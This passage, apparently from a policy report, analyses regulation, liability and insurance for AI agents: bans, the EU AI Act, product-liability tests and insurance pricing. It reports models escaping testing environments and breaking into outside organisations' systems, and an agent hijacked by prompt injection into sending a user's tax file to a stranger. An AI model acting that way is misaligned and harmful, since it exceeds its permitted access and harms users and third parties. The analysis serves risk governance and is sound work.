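Gartner's advice to block these browsers has no fixed end date, and Gartner expected that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to block them for longer. The advice is not binding, so each company decides whether to follow it and when to stop.

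Websites can block agents too. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reported in late October that US banks were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts, even when customers had given the agents their login details. The banks were also exploring ways to give agents controlled access. Banks have good reason to be strict, because a hijacked agent could move a customer's money and the bank can't easily tell whether the customer wanted the payment. Unlike an employer's ban, this limit also applies to people who use an agent at home and accept the risk. The US government's restrictions on new models in June were broader but temporary.

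Less drastic controls have become available since Gartner's warning. *Google adds security controls for AI agents in Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google outlined controls that let companies oversee agents in Chrome and curb data leaks and unauthorised actions. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ordinary access controls aren't enough, because a valid password may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. The company also has to check whom the agent is acting for and whether the task is within its permitted limits. A company that can make these checks has less need for a complete ban.

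### Why ordinary persuasion escapes the EU's ban

The limits on agents' powers do little about persuasion, since a chatbot needs only a conversation to persuade. The law can instead forbid certain kinds of persuasion, as Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has done since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) applies to a system only if it meets all of these conditions. It must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Its aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably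 likely to cause it. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

A chatbot that lies to a pensioner about an investment until they hand over their savings would probably meet every condition, because it deceives them, changes their decision and costs them a lot of money. A chatbot that uses accurate information to persuade a smoker to quit also changes a decision, but it improves the smoker's ability to decide and causes no significant harm.

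Political persuasion is harder to classify. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI seemed to persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information. A chatbot that uses only true claims, selected to favour one party, may change someone's vote without using a technique the Act forbids. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 allow for lawful persuasion that is open about its aims and leaves people free to judge for themselves. Deception is easier to establish if the chatbot uses false claims on purpose, but harm is still hard to prove. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, emphasise harm to health and finances, and one misled voter has usually suffered neither. A regulator would probably have to argue that the harm fell on voters as a group.

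These conditions are sensible for a complete ban, because without them Article 5 could forbid advertising, charity appeals and much teaching. But they also leave most of the inherent hazard outside the ban. The Act addresses that hazard more directly by requiring the companies that make the most advanced models to deal with harmful manipulation as one of several risks of large-scale harm, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

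### The power to take a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If those aren't enough, it can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These market restrictions are for serious cases, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary in WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

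Withdrawing a model because of an inherent hazard also removes its harmless uses. If the European Commission withdrew a model because attackers could hijack agents that run on it, people who used it only for translation would lose it too. A negotiated limit could be much narrower. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a procedure in which a developer offers commitments to address a risk and the Commission makes them legally binding. A developer might promise, for example, to keep its agents logged out by default, and the Commission could enforce that limit while the model stayed available to everyone.

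The first test of these powers may concern models that escaped during testing. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and other outside organisations, and about whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

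On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

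Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act very clearly doesn't cover testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, also gives the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but said it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

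The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory and these break-ins were not planned.

Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a better argument for the Commission in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo agrees that testing is arguably exempt before a company puts a model to use internally. But Pistillo argues that, for models the Act covers, the duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks applies throughout the model's life, including its development before release. On this reading, the Commission couldn't punish a company for running a risky test. If the company sells the model in Europe, though, the Commission could ask whether it had assessed the risk properly, and treat the escape as evidence that it hadn't.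 This argument is much weaker for a model that the company never sells or puts to use.

The outcome matters beyond these two companies. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers escapes, the Commission could withdraw a model from customers who use it safely but could do little about dangerous tests before the model is released.

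### Do restrictions make people less safe?

Critics of restrictions argue that people will evade them, often with less safe tools. An employee who can't use an agent on a work computer may send the same documents to one on a personal laptop, where the employer can't see what happens. Responding to Gartner's advice, Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 said that blanket bans rarely last and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser instead.

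*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers in a survey admitted secretly using AI tools that their employers had banned. *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar problem. These figures don't show how many people would have used the tools without a ban, or how often. A ban that many people break can still reduce the number of agents with access to company data. The surveys are better evidence for offering an approved agent with limited powers than for dropping bans, because an approved agent gives employees less reason to find their own.

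Restrictions can also remove a benefit that some people depend on. Someone with poor eyesight might rely on an agent to pay their bills, and would lose that help if their bank blocked every agent. Controlled access would serve this customer better. The bank could, for example, let the agent pay the electricity company and the landlord but not add a new payee.

Defenders of restrictions can reply that a limit need not be permanent. Gartner wanted companies to block AI browsers only until they could manage the risks, and Meta's Rule of Two applies only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Neither Gartner nor Meta set a standard for deciding when those conditions are met. Without a standard set in advance, employers can keep a ban forever out of caution or drop it out of impatience after a good demonstration.

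The evidence for loosening some limits is already quite strong. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most users of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that automated checks replace many requests for the user's approval. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, had earlier tried 720 injections against three Claude models in auto mode, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none succeeded. Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, hoped he was wrong but wanted more independent confirmation. He still preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

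A separate test of auto mode shows why it makes sense to lift limits one at a time. Anthropic found that the mode would have let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands. A company might reasonably decide from the injection test that its coding agent can read documentation on the open web, but it would still have good reason not to let the agent delete the production database.

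## Liability when the product worked as designed

Some harm will get past every safeguard and limit, and someone has to pay for it. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. This liability is usually "strict", so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. A knife-maker is liable if a blade flies off its handle, but not if a cook cuts a finger on a knife with no defect.

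People harmed by an inherent hazard start at a disadvantage because the developer can reply that the system did what it was supposed to do. But under some of the tests courts use to identify defects, a product can be defective even if it worked as its maker intended.

### Five American tests and one tax file

Suppose Ana asks her browser agent to clear her inbox while she is at work. One email contains hidden instructions to send her tax file to a stranger, and the agent follows them. The stranger uses the file to take out a loan in her name. Nobody can find the stranger, so Ana sues the agent's developer.

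Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the Restatements, influential summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This is probably the best test for Ana, since few people expect an assistant to post their tax file to a stranger. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide, make a similar argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The argument gets weaker as a hazard becomes common knowledge, as with sharp knives. California's courts also reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and a judge there might decide that prompt injection is too technical.

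The main alternative is to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Under the Restatement (Third) of 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Ana could argue that the agent should have waited for her approval before sending an attachment to anyone she had never written to. That would have stopped the theft and taken her a few seconds in the evening, so her claim would be strong.

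If the agent had already had this check and the attacker had got around it by taking over her accountant's email account, Ana would need to propose a further change. Hiding the text of all emails from the agent would have protected her, but it would also have left the agent unable to clear her inbox. Her claim would probably fail because the remaining hazard was inherent. She would have a better chance in California, where the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm.

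Under this test, developers' liability grows as engineering improves. A defence that works in a laboratory today, such as hiding strangers' text on web pages, may count as the reasonable alternative in a lawsuit over a product released next year.

The developer's most natural defence is comment k to section 402A, which covers "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its classic example is the rabies vaccine, which could have serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. Such a product isn't defective if the maker prepared it properly and gave an adequate warning. Courts have applied comment k mainly to medicines and medical devices, although it seems to describe inherent hazards, and an agent's convenience is a much weaker justification than saving a life. The danger also has to be unavoidable, so a developer that left out a simple approval step would struggle to use this defence. A notice that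 the agent "can make mistakes" probably wouldn't be an adequate warning either, because it wouldn't warn Ana that the agent might follow instructions in a stranger's email.

A few products are so dangerous and so nearly useless that their design is "manifestly unreasonable", and a plaintiff can win without proposing a safer design. The Restatement (Third) gives the example of an exploding cigar. Ana's agent does useful work, so she would lose on this ground whether or not a safer design existed.

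Ana could also try strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which requires no defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was. Courts consider the likelihood and severity of harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location and how valuable it is to the community. Of the five liability tests, this is the only one where a risk that remains despite reasonable care clearly helps the plaintiff. But a leaked tax file is a small harm compared with an explosion, and browser agents are becoming common, so she would almost certainly lose. If a safer design existed, it would weaken her case further by showing that care could have prevented the theft. The argument is more plausible against a company that tests a model's ability to break into other people's systems.

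Even if Ana proves a defect, she may get nothing from strict product liability, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage, and most states don't extend it to purely financial losses. She might do better with a claim for negligence, breach of contract or a violation of privacy law, though the developer's terms of service may limit some of these claims.

### When a conversation does the harm

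Before applying a test of defect, a court has to decide whether the software is a product. The leading American decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued the app's developer and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the developer argued that strict product liability didn't apply because the app was software, not a tangible good.

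In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conway also declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

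Her distinction leaves room for claims about how a company built its chatbot, such as failing to check users' ages or letting a character pass itself off as a real person. A claim that a chatbot argues too well would be much harder to bring. If a chatbot changes someone's vote with carefully selected facts, the complaint is about the ideas it expressed, and the voter has no injury of the usual kind. Design won't always be easy to separate from ideas, because a developer's design choices in training also shape what a chatbot says.

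The decision is a limited precedent because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a jury could test them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the case as part of a trend that began with lawsuits over social media addiction, in which courts look at how software functions. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is more sceptical and warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

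Later rulings have mostly been about procedure. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, finding that the state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

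Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. A widow is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Governments have also begun to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled.

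### The EU's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) avoids the argument over whether software is a product by including it in the definition. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirm that this covers AI systems used through the cloud. The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text provided. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a substantial update can bring an older system under the new ones.

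A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements. The injured person doesn't need to propose a safer design, and the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect.

Several rules help a claimant like Ana. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, and an outsider's attack doesn't reduce its liability for a defective product. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it. A developer could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent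 to be immune to prompt injection when no one knows how to build one that is. Courts have not yet decided how far to accept this argument.

Ana would probably lose anyway, because the Directive compensates only certain kinds of harm.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A browser agent sends a tax file to a stranger | No. Privacy violations and purely financial losses don't count, though data protection law may offer compensation |
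| A coding agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if the loss costs money. There may be nothing to claim if the owner has a free backup |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No. Only people can claim, and not for data they use professionally |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly. The software is a product, but information is not, so a court would have to decide which caused the illness |

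ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that resells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The EU Product Liability Directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so people harmed by some open-weight models may have nobody to sue under it.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This "development risk" defence is unlikely to help a developer that has publicly described the hazard, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both written at length about prompt injection. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered but not fixed.

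A developer might argue that it knew about prompt injection in general but couldn't have foreseen a particular attack. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument under the old rules in 1995, after a reusable mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The danger of such bottles was known, so it didn't matter that the producer couldn't have found the flaw in that bottle. If courts treat AI agents the same way, the defence will protect developers from liability only for kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. This could tempt a company to keep quiet about hazards, but that wouldn't help much when outside researchers also publish them.

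Each member state must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were behind in late summer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company, though courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

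States may also drop the development risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

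### Weil's case for paying without a defect

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for going further than negligence in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. But for the most serious AI risks, nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough. A developer could follow every accepted practice, yet still expose the public to a large risk, and owe nothing if harm occurs.

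Weil therefore wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. This would give them a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of, and to hold back a system whose risks they couldn't reduce enough.

Ordinary damages don't work for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it, or that leaves nobody to sue. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also created a risk of catastrophe. Plaintiffs would not have to prove malice or recklessness to receive them.

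Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The developer could never pay the other $9.9 trillion, so the expected unpaid harm is $9.9 trillion divided by a million, or $9.9 million. If the same system has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court, punitive damages of $990 million in that case would make the developer bear that $9.9 million on average.

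The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well, and the award may be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. If the smaller accident did $1 million of damage, Weil's award would be 990 times that. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, which gives Weil an argument, though a risky one. The scheme also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

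Critics worry that strict liability would deter useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, the patients it protects pay the developer nothing. A company might therefore withhold a tool that does more good than harm. Governments could subsidise beneficial uses, which would preserve the developer's incentive to be careful, but they would have to work out which uses deserve the money.

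Even under strict liability, the victim still has to show that a particular system caused the harm. An agent's logs could show that it sent Ana's tax file. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot changed an election result, or to divide responsibility when an attacker used several companies' models.

Finally, a developer with few assets has little to lose from a huge judgment. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would also create demand for coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, Weil among them, expect society-wide risks to need special institutions, possibly including government backstops.

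Weil's proposal suits accidents that hurt outsiders, such as PocketOS's customers, because those outsiders never accepted the risk and the damage is fairly easy to trace. It does little about harmful persuasion, where both the harm and its cause are hard to prove.

### Bills in Congress and the states

The main federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also cover financial injury, which would help Ana. But its design test largely follows the Restatement (Third), so she would usually still need to identify a reasonable alternative design.

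The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work and where they fail. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to Weil's position by proposing strict liability for certain injuries to people who weren't using the AI system. California passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the product wasn't defective.

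## Insuring against inherent hazards

A victim who wins in court may still get nothing if the company that caused the harm has no money. Insurance makes payment more likely, because the insurer collects a yearly premium from many companies and uses the money to cover the few that have a serious loss. If a small software firm's coding agent destroyed a customer's records, the firm might go bankrupt before it paid for the damage, but its insurer could still pay.

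Insurance suits inherent hazards because it doesn't depend on removing them. Careful drivers buy car insurance because they can still crash. The premium puts a price on the remaining risk, so a company can weigh that price against the benefit of letting an agent work on its live database. The insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has good reason to ask for a secure backup before it sells the policy.

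Some policies cover the customer's own losses, such as the cost of restoring a database. Liability policies cover what the customer owes to other people, so they pay victims only if the law makes the customer responsible.

### How insurers build a premium

An insurer starts setting a premium by estimating the expected loss, the average amount it thinks it will pay out in a year. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per use and by the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one failure will hit many customers at once, and adds enough to cover its costs and make a profit.

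Suppose a company's coding agent does 100,000 jobs a year, and one job in a million destroys data that costs £200,000 to replace. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. The insurer adds half because the agent works on live systems, bringing the total to £30,000. It adds another fifth for uncertainty and for failures that many customers share, bringing the total to £36,000. If the insurer needs 40% of the premium for staff, reserves and profit, it has to charge £60,000. That leaves 60% for claims, which is within the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim to pay out, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

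If the company installs a backup that the agent can't delete, and the cost of an accident drops to £20,000, the premium falls to £6,000. The company saves £54,000 a year, probably far more than the backup costs.

Rare disasters cost more to insure than frequent small accidents, even if the average loss is the same. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £20 million of damage has an expected annual loss of £20,000, the same as an agent that causes £20,000 of damage every year in small accidents. But the insurer has to keep much more money in reserve for the first agent, and it passes that cost on to the customer.

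The probability of a claim is the hardest number to estimate. Insurers usually estimate it from past claims, but AI agents change so quickly that last year's claims may not predict this year's. Trout and colleagues would instead have testers run the current agent through realistic jobs and count its failures, then attack it to see how bad a failure could get. Trout and colleagues would also give a bigger discount for a strict design such as CaMeL than for a filter that a creative attacker can get past. A customer could then compare the discount with the value of the tasks that CaMeL can't do.

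### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk, condensed from eight that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The criteria give very different results for browsing, code execution and persuasion.

| Criterion | A stranger hijacks a browser agent | A coding agent deletes data | A chatbot sways opinion |
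|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Partly, though an agent with too many powers invites attacks | Mostly | No, if the customer set out to persuade |
| The insurer can estimate its probability and cost | Partly, but new attacks make old tests unreliable | The cost is fairly easy to estimate, the probability harder | There is no agreed price for a changed opinion |
| One customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely | Often not, because one attack can work on many agents | Usually, unless a model update makes many agents fail | Often not, because one model talks to millions of people |
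| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes, if the policy caps the payment | Yes, if the policy caps the payment | Nobody can say what a swayed election costs |
| Customers can afford a premium that covers the risk | Probably, if the agent's powers are limited | Probably, if there are good backups | There are hardly any claims from which to set a premium |
| The customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose or stop taking care | An insured customer may leave the agent logged in to more accounts | An insured customer may neglect backups | A political campaign wants the effect |

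Accidents by coding agents are therefore the easiest to insure. Hijacking is harder to insure, mainly because the risk depends heavily on how the customer sets up the agent. Leung and colleagues argue that a customer whose agent has Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) should remove one of the three before buying insurance, and that insurers should ask about all three.

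Insurers don't seem to be pricing this trifecta yet. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Insurers say several products cover the hijacking of browser agents, but none expressly covers or excludes the trifecta that makes the worst hijackings possible.

Leung and colleagues found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 pairings of a threat with a product or exclusion. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 243 of these, excluded it in 91, and left their position unclear in 127. The figure of 243 is probably too high, because it relies on what insurers advertise, and their contracts may cover less.

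Insurers most often claim to cover copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information and "hallucinations", which are false statements a model makes up. Coverage is unclear for attacks that run up a customer's computing bill. Policies commonly exclude employees' unapproved use of AI. No product covers the combined losses if a major AI model fails and many insured companies suffer at once.

Ordinary persuasion isn't among the 55 threats. The closest are deepfake fraud, in which a criminal imitates someone's face or voice, and attacks that exploit a person's trust. Both usually cause a loss that the victim can quantify.

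Insurance cover also doesn't closely match the incidents that occur. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by a gradual decline in a model's performance, which seven products cover. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products cover it.

### Insurers leave, and others arrive

Most insurance policies don't mention AI but may still cover an accident that an AI agent causes, which insurers call "silent coverage". Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from March 2026 that silent coverage accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers have therefore taken on a risk without charging for it, and customers may have to go to court to find out whether their policy pays.

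American insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued three exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to the general liability policies most businesses carry.

| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
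| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies that cover a company's products and finished work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. This almost certainly includes browser and coding agents, since they run on language models. Trout and colleagues object that the definition treats a chatbot that only answers questions the same as an agent that moves money.

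It isn't clear how many insurers use the forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers. Regulators are unlikely to block the forms, having approved over 80% of AI exclusions so far, according to Trout and colleagues.

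The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone much further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and people who manage money for others. It applies to the use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity", and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. An accountant could lose cover by relying on a client's report without realising that a chatbot wrote it. Leung and colleagues judged that this exclusion applies to 39 of their 55 threats, while Verisk's forms, read narrowly, apply to 3. No leading case has yet shown how courts will read any of these exclusions.

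A few specialist firms now sell the cover that others are dropping. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for harm caused by AI agents and ties the policy to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, covers businesses that use other companies' AI, including for injuries and for financial losses that the AI's mistakes cause others. It promised customers that they wouldn't face long audits, which makes the policy easier to buy but gives Testudo less chance to find out whether a customer's agent has a dangerous set of permissions.

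Trout and colleagues think these limits are too low for the largest companies, which may need ten or a hundred times as much cover. The policies may also leave out much of the inherent hazard. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because one such failure could hit thousands of customers. The concern is reasonable, since three providers supply over 80% of business use. But if a coding agent misreads a task and deletes a database, the insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay, while the customer could blame the permissions, which the policy covers. Trout and colleagues admit that such disputes are often impossible to settle without detailed logs. A business should check for this exclusion before buying cover for its agents.

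### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents more than offset this effect.

The effect of insurance depends partly on how careful a company would be without it. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. It may also neglect safety to beat a rival, or expect the government to rescue it. Trout thinks all of this applies to the leading AI developers, and adds that start-up founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer could therefore make these developers much more careful, at least about catastrophes.

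Whether an insurer tries to prevent losses depends on whether doing so saves more than it costs. Sending engineers to inspect one customer with a $500 million policy makes sense. Inspecting 10,000 small firms with the same total cover would cost far more, so most of them would get a questionnaire instead. Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Insuring against frequent, minor pollution reduced it slightly at best and sometimes increased it, but insuring against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, reduced it.

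Insurers also do more to make customers safer when they specialise in one industry, and more still when they are mutuals, which are owned by their customers. A mutual's members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to check on each other. Strong competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the following year and benefit from the reduced risk.

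An insurer can also cut its costs by making claims harder to win, which doesn't make anyone safer. Trout cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers to help customers hide damaging information. Trout therefore favours strict liability, because hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful when even careful companies have to pay.

### Two precedents

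Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, which insurers were unwilling to provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and promised government help with the largest losses. Insurers then formed a joint body, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe.

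Nuclear insurers' prices were surprisingly accurate. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. The government's latest estimate at the time was one in 20,000 years. A later study of the actual record found that the insurers' figure was much closer.

Still, compulsory insurance had been in place for over 20 years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The biggest improvement came afterwards, when plant operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share reports of accidents. A mutual insurer supported this by charging safer plants less. Serious accidents then became much rarer. Insurance contributed to this, but so did the shock of the accident and a powerful public regulator. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector's experience stays useful for decades, while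 an inspector of AI agents might have to learn the job again every few months.

Cyber insurance covers technology closer to AI, but its results are less encouraging. Insurers have mostly profited from it. In 2017 they paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims, despite two huge global attacks. But Trout notes that they did this partly by excluding catastrophes and keeping coverage limits low. Even when a business has cyber insurance, its policy covers only 28% of losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues.

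There is some evidence that cyber insurers also made customers safer. Many now require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity in addition to a password. In a survey of German businesses, losses to insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may not explain the difference, since careful firms may be more likely to buy it and insurers may turn careless ones away. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm.

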